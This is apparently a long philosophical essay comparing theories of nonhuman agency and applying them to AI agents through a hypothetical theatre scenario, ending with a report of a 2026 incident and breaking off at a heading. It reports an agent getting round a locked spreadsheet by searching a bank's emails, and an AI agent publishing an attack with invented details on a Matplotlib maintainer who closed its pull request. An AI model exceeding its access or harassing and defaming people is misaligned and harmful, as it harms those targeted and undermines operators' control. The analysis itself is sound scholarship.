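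They also ran a small experiment on Qwen 3 32B, an open model, using a conversation in which it had drifted into talking like Aura. Without changing the text, they shifted the stored states for the model's own earlier words by about 15 per cent towards the assistant's character. When they then asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", while the edited one always called itself a language model. This preliminary evidence from one model suggests that the stored states help carry a character forward. Birch can still point out that providers often discard these states and recompute them from the transcript, though the same model then recovers nearly the same states.

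If a provider changed models halfway through a rhyme, the new model would have to reread the text and might plan to end on "habit" instead of "rabbit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that such a conversation contains two minds in succession, whereas Chalmers counts one thread. Congdon expects that a reply would still make sense if two models took turns supplying tokens, in which case there may be no thread longer than a token. He hasn't tested this, and a coherent reply would only show that coherence is weak evidence of a single author.

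Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously two views based on personas. On the first, a new individual begins whenever the character changes within a conversation. On the second view, a single mind consists of the mechanisms in a model that produce a given character, wherever that character appears, so someone who lost their account and then got the same model to produce Aura again would have recovered the same Aura. The obvious difficulty is that Aura could believe one thing in one conversation and the opposite in another, with no memory connecting them. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the conversations are like branches, and that branches disagreeing is no stranger than a person believing different things at different times.

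The account closest to Barad's is *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026). It treats characters as an emergent property of the interaction between user and model, and denies that the characters' minds would have to be inside the model. Barad would object even to the word "interaction", because it implies that the user is already fully formed before meeting the model. The objection seems right about the role of user, which people learn partly from the interface, but the manager was a person before she opened the program. Chalmers wants the best answer to the question of what a person addresses in a conversation. An engineer looking for the cause of the misread dates is asking a different question, and can reasonably give a different answer.

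### The enactive account

Enactive theories of mind use a stricter test for an agent's boundary, which is whether the agent itself makes it. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply this test to language models in *Transforming Agency*. They derive three conditions from an idea common to many definitions of agency, "a system doing something by itself according to some goals or norms". The system must produce or at least sustain itself as something distinct from its surroundings (individuality). Its norms must come from that activity (normativity). And it must be the source of its interactions with its environment, rather than merely undergo them (interactional asymmetry).

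A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism makes its parts and the membrane around them. Because it dies if this process stops, sugar is good for it and poisons are bad, and it adjusts its own movement accordingly. Barandiaran and Almendros allow that habits can take the place of metabolism. A person whose habits make them a philosopher has norms that come from maintaining that identity, such as wanting to write a good paper.

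Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a language model isn't an individual, since engineers and data centres keep it going and its own activity doesn't affect it. They also find it hard to say whether the system would be the input as the model transforms it, the fixed operations that transform it, or the hardware, which is unaffected by either. On their account, the model doesn't meet the normativity condition because its training targets came from outside and nothing is at stake for it. It partly meets the third condition, since a bare model only reacts to prompts, but one with planning, tools and memory can write text that guides its own later steps. They compare the bare model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs.

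Beckmann and Butlin's experiment changed a model's answers without changing the text, which counts against Barandiaran and Almendros's claim that the model has no internal states and that nothing remains of what it processes except the history of outputs. Barandiaran and Almendros also hold that a model never recognises its mistakes unless someone prompts it to, but this matters less for an agent in a loop, where an error message from a tool can serve as the prompt. Their main point survives because it concerns where norms come from, which better performance wouldn't change.

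By their conditions, there were no AI agents at the theatre on Wednesday morning. This is less drastic than it sounds, because the conditions are for autonomous agency. The accounts copy does not meet them, since it did not choose its target of £20 and nothing happens to it if the theatre misses the target. It still pursued a goal, restoring the price each time the other copy cut it.

The shared file is a harder case for Barandiaran and Almendros. Suppose one copy writes "always check the seating plan before a discount", and every later run follows the note and copies it forward. This is a habit of sorts, sustained by the agents' own activity. But it would lack the risk of breakdown that Barandiaran and Almendros require, unless losing the habit somehow threatened the system that has it.

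Barad could accept the bacterium as an example, since intra-actions need not involve humans and the membrane is a boundary that a material process makes. The difference is that Barad doesn't require the agent to make its own boundary. For Barad, a boundary that engineers set in a configuration file is as real as one that a cell builds.

### Finding the same agent again

To judge whether an AI agent is reliable, people must be able to identify the same agent over time. The agent that passed a test in March must be the one that handles refunds in June. But if each arrangement produces its own things, there may be no fact about whether the agent in the test and the agent at the refund desk are the same. Some of Barad's statements encourage this worry, such as the claim that things are indeterminate outside particular intra-actions and the remark that "Boundaries do not sit still".

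A Baradian can reply that a boundary may be enacted and still be real and lasting. Barad denies that the form of an apparatus is an arbitrary choice, and describes matter as a process that stabilises as well as destabilises. The 2003 essay also mentions "locally stabilized phenomena" that people trade between laboratories and cultures. A physicist in another city can build the same two slits and get the same stripes. Similarly, anyone who compares the weights from March with the weights from June, digit by digit, will get the same result.

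This answers the part of the objection that claims nothing can be re-identified, but it doesn't let us predict what will stay the same when the arrangement changes. For the two slits, an equation predicts how adding the device will change the stripes. Barad has nothing comparable for AI agents, so we have to look at the agents themselves.

The research on personas that Beckmann and Butlin review provides some evidence. One group had three open models play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and recorded their internal states. In all three models, the largest difference was between roles close to the trained assistant, such as teacher and librarian, and fantastical ones such as demon. Another group trained models on narrow material, bad medical advice in one case and extreme sports in another. The models shifted towards malicious behaviour, and their internal states changed in closely related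 directions. These results suggest that researchers can recognise some characters across unrelated conversations. It is less certain that such characters have sharp boundaries, as they would have to if a persona were one mind across many conversations.

Barad could welcome these findings, because a measurement of internal states is another apparatus making a cut. But the theory would have fitted just as well if every conversation had produced a character from nothing. It allows for re-identifying an agent but gives little help in doing so. If the theatre tests the accounts copy alone and then connects it to the shared notes file, the weights will be identical, but the manager will need a second test to find out whether the copy still behaves as it did in the first.

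## Accounts that rank kinds of nonhuman agency

Bennett puts storms, bacteria and people on one undivided continuum, and Barad finds agency in any relation that draws a boundary. Neither gives a way to distinguish a glacier's agency from an AI agent's. Four other thinkers agree that nonhumans act but sort nonhuman agency into kinds or grades. The literary theorist N. Katherine Hayles asks whether a thing interprets information, and the sociologist of science Andrew Pickering asks whether it acts on intentions. The philosopher Manuel DeLanda looks at how parts combine into wholes with tendencies of their own. The biologist Michael Levin asks how far a system's goals reach in space and time.

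### Hayles on cognizers

In *Unthought* (2017), Hayles defines cognition as "a process that interprets information within contexts that connect it with meaning". Interpreting requires choosing between alternatives, though by choice she doesn't mean free will. A review in Electronic Book Review quotes her example of a tree that moves its leaves to catch more sun, which she calls a choice even though the tree's genes program the movement. She calls anything that can choose in this limited sense a "cognizer", including all living things and many technical systems. Material processes and inanimate objects are noncognizers, such as a glacier, which can't choose a sunny plain over a shady valley.

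Hayles had described the difference in *Cognition Everywhere* (2014) as an "intention toward" something. Termites follow simple rules about scent trails and build a mound that protects the colony, whereas a glacier protects nothing, and anyone who knows the forces on it can calculate its path. Calculability is a weak criterion, because anyone who knows a simple program and its input can also calculate what it will do, and Hayles counts programs as cognizers. Protection is a better criterion because it at least identifies a purpose for the mound.

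She shares the new materialists' wish to stop treating humans as the only agents that matter, but she complains that they don't distinguish between kinds of "force." She writes that a passage by Elizabeth Grosz, a philosopher who draws on Deleuze, "remains extremely imprecise about the nature of 'force'" and ignores distinctions that scientists have studied at length. The reviewer in Electronic Book Review objects that she never engages with Deleuze himself, and that a concept may serve a different purpose in philosophy than in physics. The objection is fair, but if "force" covers both gravity acting on ice and a manager's request to a program, the theory needs another word to separate them, because only the request has to be read before it takes effect.

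In *Cognitive Modes and Their Relation to Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Hayles refines the definition with five criteria. A cognizer senses its surroundings, interprets what it senses, responds flexibly, anticipates and learns. She wants the criteria to exclude inflexible adaptations and devices that work only by automatic feedback, such as thermostats.

Hayles counts the early hatching of tree frog embryos in Costa Rica as cognition. The embryos hatch early if a snake attacks the eggs, and a biologist saw some burst out while the snake held the eggs in its mouth. In 1853 Eduard Pflüger removed the brains of several frogs and put acid-soaked paper on their bellies. A leg wiped at the acid, and if he cut that leg off, the other leg made the same motion. Hayles classes this response as noncognitive because she sees no flexibility, anticipation or learning in it. But using the other leg looks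 like changing the means to reach the same end, which is what pursuing a goal requires. A system can therefore have some agency in that sense without being a cognizer.

Hayles counts bacteria as cognizers. In *When We Became Posthuman*, she told Damiani (2025) that all life forms process and interpret information, "even viruses". Learning is the hardest criterion for bacteria to meet. Researchers at the Weizmann Institute repeatedly gave *E. coli* the sugar lactose, followed by maltose. After several generations, the bacteria activated their genes for using maltose as soon as they detected lactose. When the maltose stopped coming, later generations lost the response. This resembles the conditioning of Pavlov's dogs, but the lineage changed rather than any individual bacterium, and Hayles accepts that it still counts as an adaptation. A single *E. coli* does have a very short memory, because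 it compares the food around it now with the food a few seconds ago. It is much less clear what learning would be in a virus.

### Hayles on computers and language models

Several theorists of biosemiotics, the study of signs in living things, deny that computers are cognizers, arguing that programmers give computers all their aims. Hayles (2019), in *Can Computers Create Meanings*, calls this "biologism", the error of expecting machines to meet the conditions that life had to meet. Organisms had to maintain themselves to exist, while computers develop in partnership with people, who give them purposes. On her account, a purpose can serve the same function for a computer as survival does for an organism. One of her examples is a system for docking with a free-flying satellite, which estimates the satellite's position from camera images, interprets the scene and makes a plan that can handle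 unexpected events. She calls such systems end-directed. This one can operate on its own in space, but computers aren't autonomous in the way that organisms are, and she holds the people who design and run them responsible for them.

This conflicts with Barandiaran and Almendros's view that an agent's norms have to come from its own activity. Hayles seems right that a system can interpret information for a purpose somebody else gave it, as an employee often does. But her standard is much looser for computers than for frogs. She finds anticipation in any program with an if/then rule, and even in the beginner's exercise that prints "Hello, World!", because the words appear only if the calculation finishes. By that standard, a chip that switches on a boiler whenever the room falls below 20 degrees also anticipates, although her five criteria are supposed to exclude such devices.

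Hayles argues that language models meet the criteria if one allows that they sense a "conceptual" environment, built from human texts, instead of a physical one. They interpret it through the correlations they have learned, give varied responses even to the same prompt, and can predict how people will react. She therefore regards them as cognitive systems. But she says they lack bodies, emotions, desires and long-term memory, among other things, and concludes that they do not have selves in the human sense. She has not been consistent about desires. In *Literary Texts as Cognitive Assemblages*, Hayles (2018) attributed beliefs, desires and intentions to a small program that fills slots in a poem with random words. She used "desire" there to mean only fulfilling the functions that the program specifies, and a language model surely has desires of that sort if the poetry program does.

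Hayles's *Bacteria to AI* (2025) offers an "integrated cognitive framework" that ranges from bacteria to "some forms of artificial intelligence". In the interview with Damiani, she agreed that parts of the book were already obsolete and pointed to the discovery that many language models rely on quick rules that work well enough rather than on "reasoning as such". That discovery does not affect her main claim, because none of her five criteria requires reasoning.

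The theatre's AI agents come closer to her criteria than the version of ChatGPT she tested. She wrote that a model loses its memory of a session when the session ends, but the theatre's copies keep a notes file. She defines learning as changing one's behaviour because of earlier experience, and the copies can do this using their notes, without any change to their weights. She also suggests that long-term memory might lead a model towards a sense of self, though that would take much more than a record of ticket prices.

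### The cognitive assemblage

Hayles keeps the idea of an assemblage but distinguishes the cognizers in it from the material forces. She describes a cognitive assemblage as a shifting network in which human and technical cognizers exchange information, interpretations and meanings. The network also contains energy flows and material goods, which the cognizers "direct, use, and interpret." Her examples include combat drones with their pilots and lawyers, airport control towers, and the electrical grid.

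This lets us say more about the 2003 blackout than Bennett does. Following the biosemioticians, Hayles treats the possibility of error as a mark of interpretation. A protective relay can mistake a heavy load for a short circuit and disconnect a healthy line, as one did in Ohio that afternoon. The current can flow where nobody wants it, but it can't make a mistake. Someone trying to prevent another blackout can therefore learn from asking how each relay and operator interpreted the situation, but not from asking the same about the wire.

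Hayles agrees with Bennett that agency is distributed, and she told Damiani that it would be a "disastrous mistake" to think humans are the only agents in these networks. But she maintains that people can also act as individuals. If Anna Karenina throws herself in front of a train, all the bacteria in her body die too, which is hardly in their interest, so Hayles thinks we have to say that Anna decided as an individual. In her view, people sometimes act as individuals and sometimes as collectives of organisms, and a theory that forbids any boundary would miss the difference. The same may be true of an AI agent, which could act on its own instructions in one task and pass on a colleague's note in the next.

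### Pickering on intentions

In *The Mangle of Practice* (1995), Pickering describes science as work in a world that is always doing things, as the weather does. Scientists build a machine, see what it does, and change something if it does not do what they wanted. He calls the obstacles they meet "resistance" and their adjustments "accommodation". Human and material agency shape each other through this back-and-forth, which he compares to a mangle, an old machine for squeezing water out of laundry.

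One of his cases is the bubble chamber, which the physicist Donald Glaser invented in the early 1950s. Glaser wanted to study strange particles in cosmic rays on a small scale, away from the big accelerator laboratories. The chamber holds a liquid heated under pressure above its normal boiling point. If the pressure drops just before a charged particle passes through, the particle leaves a trail of bubbles. Glaser tried to let each arriving cosmic ray trigger the drop in pressure, but no tracks appeared, because the traces faded before the chamber could respond. The chamber worked at an accelerator, where he knew in advance when the particles would come, so he took it there and ended up in the kind of physics he had hoped to avoid. The liquid's behavior had changed his goals as well as his methods.

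Pickering treats people and things symmetrically except when it comes to intentions. Glaser worked towards a device that did not yet exist, and Pickering couldn't make sense of scientists' work without such goals. He didn't need to attribute goals to the liquid, or to microbes and machine tools. A glacier and a bacterium therefore both have only material agency. In a power grid, engineers have captured material agency in a machine, and only the staff have intentions.

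AI agents upset this asymmetry, at least as a rule about what is needed to explain events. Nobody could predict the theatre's ticket prices from the material facts about the notes file without knowing the accounts copy's instructions. Claude's planning of the rhyme with "rabbit" also suggests that the goal is not always just the observer's interpretation.

Pickering could reply that the intention belongs to the manager and that the program carries it out. This works for a ticket machine but less well for the double payment to the lighting supplier. The manager had no intention about the bank's emails, and the agent's choice of them makes sense only in view of the letter it was to write. Pickering could better reply that Glaser's goal changed when the liquid resisted, whereas the box-office copy met resistance every night and kept halving the price. That difference is real in the example,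 but it may be due to the copy's instructions. A manager could tell the copy to propose another way of filling seats after two failures, and then see whether its plans developed under resistance as Glaser's did.

### DeLanda on wholes and tendencies

DeLanda, like Bennett, takes the assemblage from Deleuze and Guattari, but he is more exact about what holds one together. In *A New Philosophy of Society* (2006), he defines it as a whole whose properties emerge from the interaction of its parts. The parts keep an identity apart from the whole, so a part can leave one whole and join another, where it will interact differently. He calls the links between such parts "relations of exteriority". They are the opposite of Barad's intra-actions, which produce the things they relate.

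DeLanda's account fits the theatre's model. An engineer can copy the model's weights into a hospital's booking system without changing a single number, but the model will exercise different capacities there, since for DeLanda a capacity depends on what else is there to act on or be acted on by. A knife in a drawer is sharp, but it can cut only if there is something to cut. This helps to explain why the accounts copy would need a second test after joining the shared notes.

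DeLanda also distinguishes capacities from tendencies, and in *Assemblage Theory* (2016) he continues to model tendencies as attractors. An attractor is a state, or a cycle of states, that a system approaches from a range of starting points. For example, if a cup of tea starts at temperature T₀ in a room at temperature R, its temperature after time t is roughly R + (T₀ − R)e^(−kt), where k depends on the cup. Whatever the value of T₀, the second term approaches zero, so the tea approaches R. The tea has this tendency even while a hotplate keeps it from cooling.

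A power grid's tendencies can disappear as its load grows. Suppose a source at voltage E supplies a load that draws power P through a line of reactance X, which is the line's opposition to alternating current. If one ignores the line's resistance, and the load draws no reactive power, the voltage V at the load satisfies V² = ½(E² ± √(E⁴ − 4X²P²)). The grid normally settles at the higher of the two solutions. As the load grows, the solutions approach each other until they meet at P = E²/(2X), and beyond that point the line cannot supply the load at any voltage. The 2003 blackout had other causes too, but the equation gives a precise meaning to the claim that a heavily loaded grid tends to fail, which Bennett's concepts of trajectory and *shi* express only intuitively.

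DeLanda sorts things by their properties, tendencies and capacities rather than ranking them. In his "flat" ontology, every assemblage is an individual with its own history, and a city is as real as the people in it. A glacier is an assemblage because its slow flow emerges from crystals that don't flow that way alone. So is a bacterium, which can pass a loop of DNA to a neighbour that then uses it for its own purposes. The theatre's two copies also form an assemblage, because together they produce a daily cycle in the ticket price that neither would produce alone. The cycle is an attractor, because if the manager set a different low price by hand, the accounts copy would restore the full price that night and the cycle would resume.

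But the tea also has an attractor. Distinguishing it from the accounts copy requires knowing what each does when its usual path is blocked. DeLanda's concepts allow for that question, since finding a new path is a capacity, but the presence of an attractor doesn't answer it.

### Levin on the reach of goals

In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), Michael Levin adopts William James's idea that intelligence is the ability to reach the same end by different means, and looks for it in cells and tissues as well as in animals. In one of his laboratory's experiments, tadpoles with scrambled faces still grew into largely normal frogs. Their eyes and jaws moved along unusual paths and stopped in about the right places. Levin concludes that the tissue was working towards an anatomical goal.

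Michael Levin grades goal-directed systems by the size of their goals. In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (2019), he introduced the cognitive light cone, the reach in space and time of the largest goal a system can pursue. The name comes from physics, where a light cone contains the events that a signal can reach from a given point. A bacterium's goals concern the sugar very close by over the next few moments. A dog's goals reach further, but not to what happens in the next town in a month's time. People can work for ends they won't live to see. The cone measures goals rather than senses, so a telescope that collects light from distant galaxies doesn't have a large one.

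Cones can grow and shrink. Cells in a body exchange electrical signals, and together they pursue goals that no single cell could, such as building a limb. Levin explains cancer partly as a breakdown of this exchange. A cell that stops exchanging signals with its neighbours returns to the goals of a single cell and treats the rest of the body as its surroundings. Hayles also reports work in which Levin and Chris Fields argue that even telling one thing from another uses energy, so bacteria detect only differences they can act on. They call the boundaries an organism perceives "purely epistemic", meaning relative to the observing system, whereas Barad takes a boundary to be a physical fact about the whole arrangement.

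By Levin's measure, a glacier has practically no cone. A power grid keeps its supply steady across a region, but only for as long as its controls last, and it has plans for the next decade only if its planners count as part of it. The size of an AI agent's cone depends on where one draws the agent's boundary. A single run at the theatre has a goal that lasts a few minutes, while the accounts copy together with its notes file can maintain an average price for weeks. Although the two copies share a memory, together they have no larger goal about the price than either has alone. Connecting systems therefore doesn't always extend their cones the way connecting cells does.

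To measure the cone, which is the reach of a system's goals, one would have to block a step, come back after a month and see whether the system had found another way. It would be a mistake to measure it by what a model can write about, because the same model could write a fluent plan for the theatre's next fifty years without any later run taking a step to carry it out.

Levin also places systems on the scale by what it takes to change their behaviour. One has to rebuild a clock, but one can reset a thermostat, train a dog and argue with a person. An AI agent is unusual because all four methods work on it. Engineers can edit its internal states, a manager can rewrite its instructions, a developer can train it further, and it will often change course when someone gives it a reason. This range makes the agent hard to put in one place on the scale, but it isn't evidence that the agent is more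 of a mind than a dog is.

### How the four compare

| Thinker and criterion | Glacier | Power grid | Bacterium | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hayles: interprets information | No | Yes, in its relays and staff, though not in the current | Yes, minimally | Yes, by extension from language models |
| Pickering: acts on intentions | No | Only its staff do | No | Not on his original terms, but explaining its behaviour seems to require intentions |
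| DeLanda: emergent whole, detachable parts, tendencies | Yes | Yes, with a stable state that can vanish | Yes | Yes, with a model that can run elsewhere |
| Levin: reach of its goals | Practically none | A region, for as long as its controls last | A tiny distance, for moments | From minutes to weeks, depending on memory and boundary |

The order differs from row to row, so there is no single scale of agency on which to place an AI agent. Hayles ranks a bacterium well above a simple machine tool, but Pickering puts the two together. A bacterium meets Barandiaran and Almendros's conditions for an autonomous agent and the theatre's accounts copy doesn't, but by Levin's measure the copy's goals reach much further than the bacterium's.

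### The charge of hierarchy

New materialists want to remove the ranking that puts humans at the top, and they can object that these accounts restore it with more levels. Hayles and Sampson discuss this objection in *Unthought Meets The Assemblage Brain* (2018). Sampson, whose approach draws on new materialism, argues that noncognizers can also affect other bodies and be affected by them. A storm that changes direction because people have warmed the sea makes what he calls a nonintentional decision, and a theory that deals only with cognizers would leave it out. He also distrusts any picture in which each level rises above the last "like a staircase leading to consciousness".

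Hayles answers that the levels in her account affect each other in both directions, and that a lower level keeps making its own meanings after passing a signal upwards. She also wants terms that computer scientists can recognise, so that people in the humanities can discuss the systems that run airports and power grids with the people who build those systems. She doubts that "intensities" and "deterritorializations" will work for this purpose. She also thinks the boundary between the living and the nonliving is worth keeping, even if it is permeable.

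Sampson is right that ranking things by cognition doesn't measure their influence. A storm can change more lives in an afternoon than any bacterium, and a list of the cognizers in a flood would leave out the water. But this is a reason to keep the two measures separate, and Sampson himself ranks bodies by influence when he says that his approach can show "which body has the most potent capacity to affect". That ranking can't replace the others, because a forecaster needs the sea temperature to predict where the storm will go, while predicting what the accounts copy will do next requires its instructions. Calling both the storm's path and the copy's next action decisions hides this difference.

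His better argument is that we find intentions in other things by comparing them with our own, so if a computer ever developed intentions of its own, we would not recognise them. Hayles runs a real risk of missing them because she puts conscious human thinking at the top of a pyramid, as does Pickering because his standard for intention is a scientist with a plan. The risk is smaller for Levin, whose work with tadpoles shows that one can find a system's goal by disturbing the system and watching what it restores, without knowing beforehand what the goal is or whether it resembles any of ours.

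The charge of hierarchy is strongest when a ranking of abilities becomes a ranking of what deserves care. Larsen (2026), reviewing Hayles's *Bacteria to AI* under the same title, quotes Hayles's hope that humans will become guardians of "the welfare of all cognitive beings, biological as well as technical". This guardianship would cover a satellite's docking program, but a glacier would matter only through the people, plants and animals that depend on its meltwater. Bennett would reject that result, and the five criteria do not require it. They were meant to distinguish cognition from adaptation, and a separate argument would be needed to show that whatever interprets information has a welfare to protect.

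## Whether these theories describe AI agents better than constructivism does

Hayles, Levin, DeLanda and Pickering disagree about how much agency a bacterium has, but they all judge it by what the bacterium does. Constructivists look at how people interpret a thing. The first approach seems to suit AI agents better, because an agent can take steps that no designer, seller or user had in mind. New materialists can attribute those steps to the agent regardless of how people interpret them.

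### The argument and its premises

The argument for new materialism goes like this:

1. According to constructivism, a machine has whatever agency groups of people attribute to it.
2. AI agents do things that nobody planned or had attributed to them.
3. According to new materialism, a thing can act without anyone attributing agency to it.
4. So new materialism describes AI agents better.

Premise 1 is unfair to Pinch and Bijker. In their history of the air tyre, they accept that the tyre was faster and argue that social groups decided what its speed meant. A constructivist of this kind can accept that the theatre's agent got round a locked spreadsheet, and add that the manager and the software company will decide whether this was initiative, a fault or a breach of security.

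Premise 2 treats planning and attribution as the same thing. Nobody planned the detour through the bank's emails, but the manager can read the log that evening and conclude that the agent found another way. Constructivists allow attribution to come after the act, since the cycling public credited the tyre with speed only after the race. Refuting them would require an act that nobody ever attributed to the agent, but anyone who cited such an act would be attributing it to the agent. "Planned" is also ambiguous. The manager did not foresee this detour, but people buy AI agents so that they don't have to foresee every step.

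Premise 3 is true of Bennett's theory, in which a storm acts whether or not anyone notices it. It is less clearly true of Latour's, in which the definition of an actant includes anything to which others grant activity. In Barad's theory, what counts as the agent depends on the whole arrangement, which may include the people who label it.

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because the argument uses "agency" in two senses. When constructivists say that people confer agency, they usually mean a status close to being answerable for an act. New materialists mean making a difference to what happens. Both can be right about the same letter, since the program's search may be why it went to the wrong supplier, while custom and law determine who has to apologise. The detour is interesting because it involves a third meaning, the pursuit of a goal.

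### Constructivism at its strongest

In *The Machine at Work* (1997), Keith Grint and Steve Woolgar went further than Pinch and Bijker by treating a technology as a text. They argue that a machine's capacities are the outcome of interpretation by designers, users and experts, so nobody can read them directly off the machine. Some of these people are better placed than others to make their interpretation prevail. The computer scientist Rob Kling had objected that guns kill people and roses do not, whatever anyone says about them. Grint and Woolgar replied that people have to establish what happened even in a shooting.

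They are right that we learn what a gun did through somebody's interpretation, but it doesn't follow that what the gun did depends on the interpretation, since the victim is dead before the pathologist arrives. Their view is more plausible for AI agents, where people often agree on the effects but disagree on how to describe them. Two engineers could read the same log, and one could conclude that the theatre's agent worked out a way round the lock while the other concluded that the model produced a likely continuation of the text. They couldn't tell from the log alone which description is better.

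In *Agents without Agency* (2025), Greta Timaite and Michael Castelle of the University of Warwick argue that agency is a status that arises in social interaction and can vary with the observer. They support this partly with linguistic anthropology. Some languages, such as Samoan, can grammatically mark the doer of an action, which gives anthropologists evidence of whom or what speakers treat as an agent. They also cite an experiment in which some people who talked to a chatbot came to regard it as an agent and others did not.

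Timaite and Castelle take their definition of agency from the anthropologists N. J. Enfield and Paul Kockelman, who divide it into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility consists of controlling one's behaviour, composing it to achieve something, and anticipating how others will react. Accountability also has three parts: others may praise or blame the behaviour, accept that the agent was entitled to it, or expect it as a duty. Timaite and Castelle checked six definitions of an agent from 1990s AI and robotics research against this list. All six include control and composition, but only Cristiano Castelfranchi's includes anticipation or any part of accountability, because he thought one agent could owe another a favour.

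They then suggest questions for people who use AI agents today. Would you blame the agent for a failure? Is it truly answerable for what it did? Would you give it a present and expect one in return? They conclude that if these questions sound absurd, the product isn't an agent in the social sense, however many tools it can use.

Timaite and Castelle also ask who gains from the word. They quote OpenAI's "agenticness", which the company presented as a potentially helpful property of its systems, and Google's slogan of an "agentic era". If the public believes that a model acts for itself, a company can more easily blame the model. They claim only that this incentive exists, not that firms chose the word for this purpose.

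Their questions are good, but their conclusion that agency is meaningless without accountability goes too far. A wolf that loses a deer at a river and picks up its trail on the other side is pursuing a goal, though nobody thinks the wolf is answerable for the deer. Their own definition also includes flexibility, which does not depend on anyone's opinion as accountability does, since an observer can be wrong about whether a program changes its method when the first one fails. They call talk of "increasing" agency nonsensical, but one can count how often the theatre's agent gets round a locked file this year and compare it with last year. Their claim is stronger if limited to accountability, which doesn't come in amounts that an engineer could measure.

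Timaite and Castelle also use the theory to criticise experiments on deception. If a researcher tells a model that it wants something that requires deception, the prompt has already given the model a goal and a duty to pursue it. They compare such researchers to Azande diviners, who look for the hidden agent behind a misfortune because they already assume there is one. The criticism applies to experiments with such prompts, but it would not explain a harmful act that no prompt had requested.

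### Posthumanist and more-than-human writing on AI

Posthumanists have mostly discussed language models rather than agents. Claudio Celis Bueno and Jernej Markelj start from an argument by the computational linguist Emily Bender, who defines meaning as a relation between words and what a speaker intends by them. Because a language model learns only from words, she argues, its output has no meaning, and we wrongly imagine a mind behind it. Constructivists would also attribute the apparent agency to the people who read the text, but they wouldn't consider those people mistaken.

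Celis Bueno and Markelj (2024), in *Towards a Posthumanist Critique of Large Language Models*, object that she divides the world into autonomous humans and passive tools. They describe a language model as an assemblage of developers, moderators, users, training data, mathematical models, servers, cables, electricity and cooling water, all on one "horizontal ontological plane". Agency, they argue, arises from the connections between these components. To keep track of unequal power, they adopt the term "control assemblages" for groupings that give platforms leverage over people. In their view, regulating language models requires regulating these wider arrangements as well as the software.

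The list gives a regulator many places to start, but much of it would also describe an aluminium smelter, which has engineers, markets, machines, cooling water and a high demand for electricity. Their claim that users and models continually reshape each other would be harder to apply to a smelter, since it rests on people adjusting their questions to the answers they get and companies training new models on the results.

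Design researchers have a more practical version of this approach, often called more-than-human design, which treats things as participants in everyday life. In *Co-performance* (2018), Lenneke Kuijer and Elisa Giaccardi propose treating artefacts as performing everyday practices alongside people. They prefer this to calling a product "smart", which suggests an ability the product has by itself. People and artefacts are good at different things, and the suitable division of work between them can change once a product is in use. The theatre's agent might at first only draft refund letters. After a year, the manager might let it send the letters for small refunds, then take the job back after it offends a loyal supplier. Co-performance describes such adjustments well because it doesn't assume that the participants are equal or that their roles are permanent.

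The philosopher of technology Benjamin Bratton writes specifically about AI agents in *Agentworld*, a call for papers for the research programme Antikythera. He describes an agent as a "highly decomposable assemblage" of model, persona, memory, skills, permissions, tools and the software that runs them. The user sees one consistent character because people expect one when they deal with something capable. On his account, no individual agent exists in the weights before a session begins. It forms when a particular context sets the model going, and it can form differently next time.

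Bratton also separates "performed subjectivity", the character an agent presents, from "functional agency", what it gets done. Most people infer one from the other, because we take human actions to reveal intentions. He warns developers that training an agent to have a virtuous character may not ensure good consequences. This warning applies to AI agents but not to a storm, which has no character to present. But a call for papers sets out questions for others to investigate, and Bratton offers little evidence about how much an agent's effects differ from what its character suggests.

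### A theory that already includes electricity

Bennett counted electricity among the actants of the 2003 blackout, and Celis Bueno and Markelj put electricity on the same plane as the people who build language models. A theory this broad can count AI agents as actants without revision. This makes it hard to say what new materialists could learn from AI agents, or how the existence of AI agents could be evidence for new materialism.

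Bayes's theorem makes the difficulty more exact. Let T be the theory and E an observation, such as the theatre's agent searching elsewhere when it finds the spreadsheet locked. Then P(T | E) = P(T) × P(E | T) / P(E). If accepting the theory doesn't change how likely we think the observation is, then P(E | T) = P(E), and so P(T | E) = P(T). An agent that gave up at the first locked file would also have been an actant, so seeing this one search elsewhere should leave our confidence in the theory unchanged.

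The best reply is that new materialism is a way of investigating, as Latour suggested when he compared his theory to cartography. Surveyors can lay the same grid over any coast and learn a lot from using it, even though the grid doesn't predict the coast's shape. Calling everything an actant is similarly useful if it leads people to notice the locked file, the standing instructions or the cooling water. This defence is reasonable, but it changes the claim. New materialism would be better than constructivism only if the people who used it found out more, and its supporters would have to show this case by case.

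A second reply is that constructivism has the same weakness. People call cars temperamental and printers malicious, so a theory of attribution can cover AI agents just as easily. This reply applies less to Timaite and Castelle, because they predicted that 2025 would not be "the year of the AI agent", since blaming or thanking one would still sound absurd. Six weeks into 2026, many people were arguing about whether to blame an AI agent.

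### The attack on a Matplotlib maintainer

Matplotlib is a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, with about 130 million downloads a month. Volunteers maintain it, and one of them, Scott Shambaugh, had noticed that replacing a certain function would make some of the code faster. He wrote up the change as an exercise for newcomers instead of making it himself.

An AI agent named MJ Rathbun took up the exercise. It ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets people give an agent its own accounts, scheduled tasks and a file called SOUL.md that describes its personality. In the blog post *First Open Source Contribution*, Rathbun (2026) reported replacing all 52 uses of the function in 20 files, after which the project's automatic checks failed. The old function, column_stack, can place a list of 19 numbers as a new column beside a table of 19 rows and 3 columns. The faster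 vstack fails on the same input because it adds the list as a new row underneath, and 19 numbers don't fit into a row of 3.

Shambaugh closed the request because the agent's website identified it as an AI agent and the exercise was for people. On 11 February 2026, an attack on him of about 1,100 words appeared on the agent's blog. According to his first post on the affair, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent had searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and looked up personal information about him. It accused him of prejudice and of protecting his territory out of insecurity, and presented invented details as facts. It later published an apology.

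The operator came forward anonymously some days later. In his statement, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), he describes the project as a kind of social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. He says that he didn't order the attack or read it before it appeared, and that when the agent told him about other people's comments, he usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". Nobody has verified his account. Shambaugh put the odds at 75 per cent that the agent wrote the attack without direction, 20 per cent that the operator directed or approved it, and 5 per cent that a person was posing as an AI. The heading of the database's entry, *Incident 1373*, still includes the word "allegedly".

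### Who or what wrote the attack

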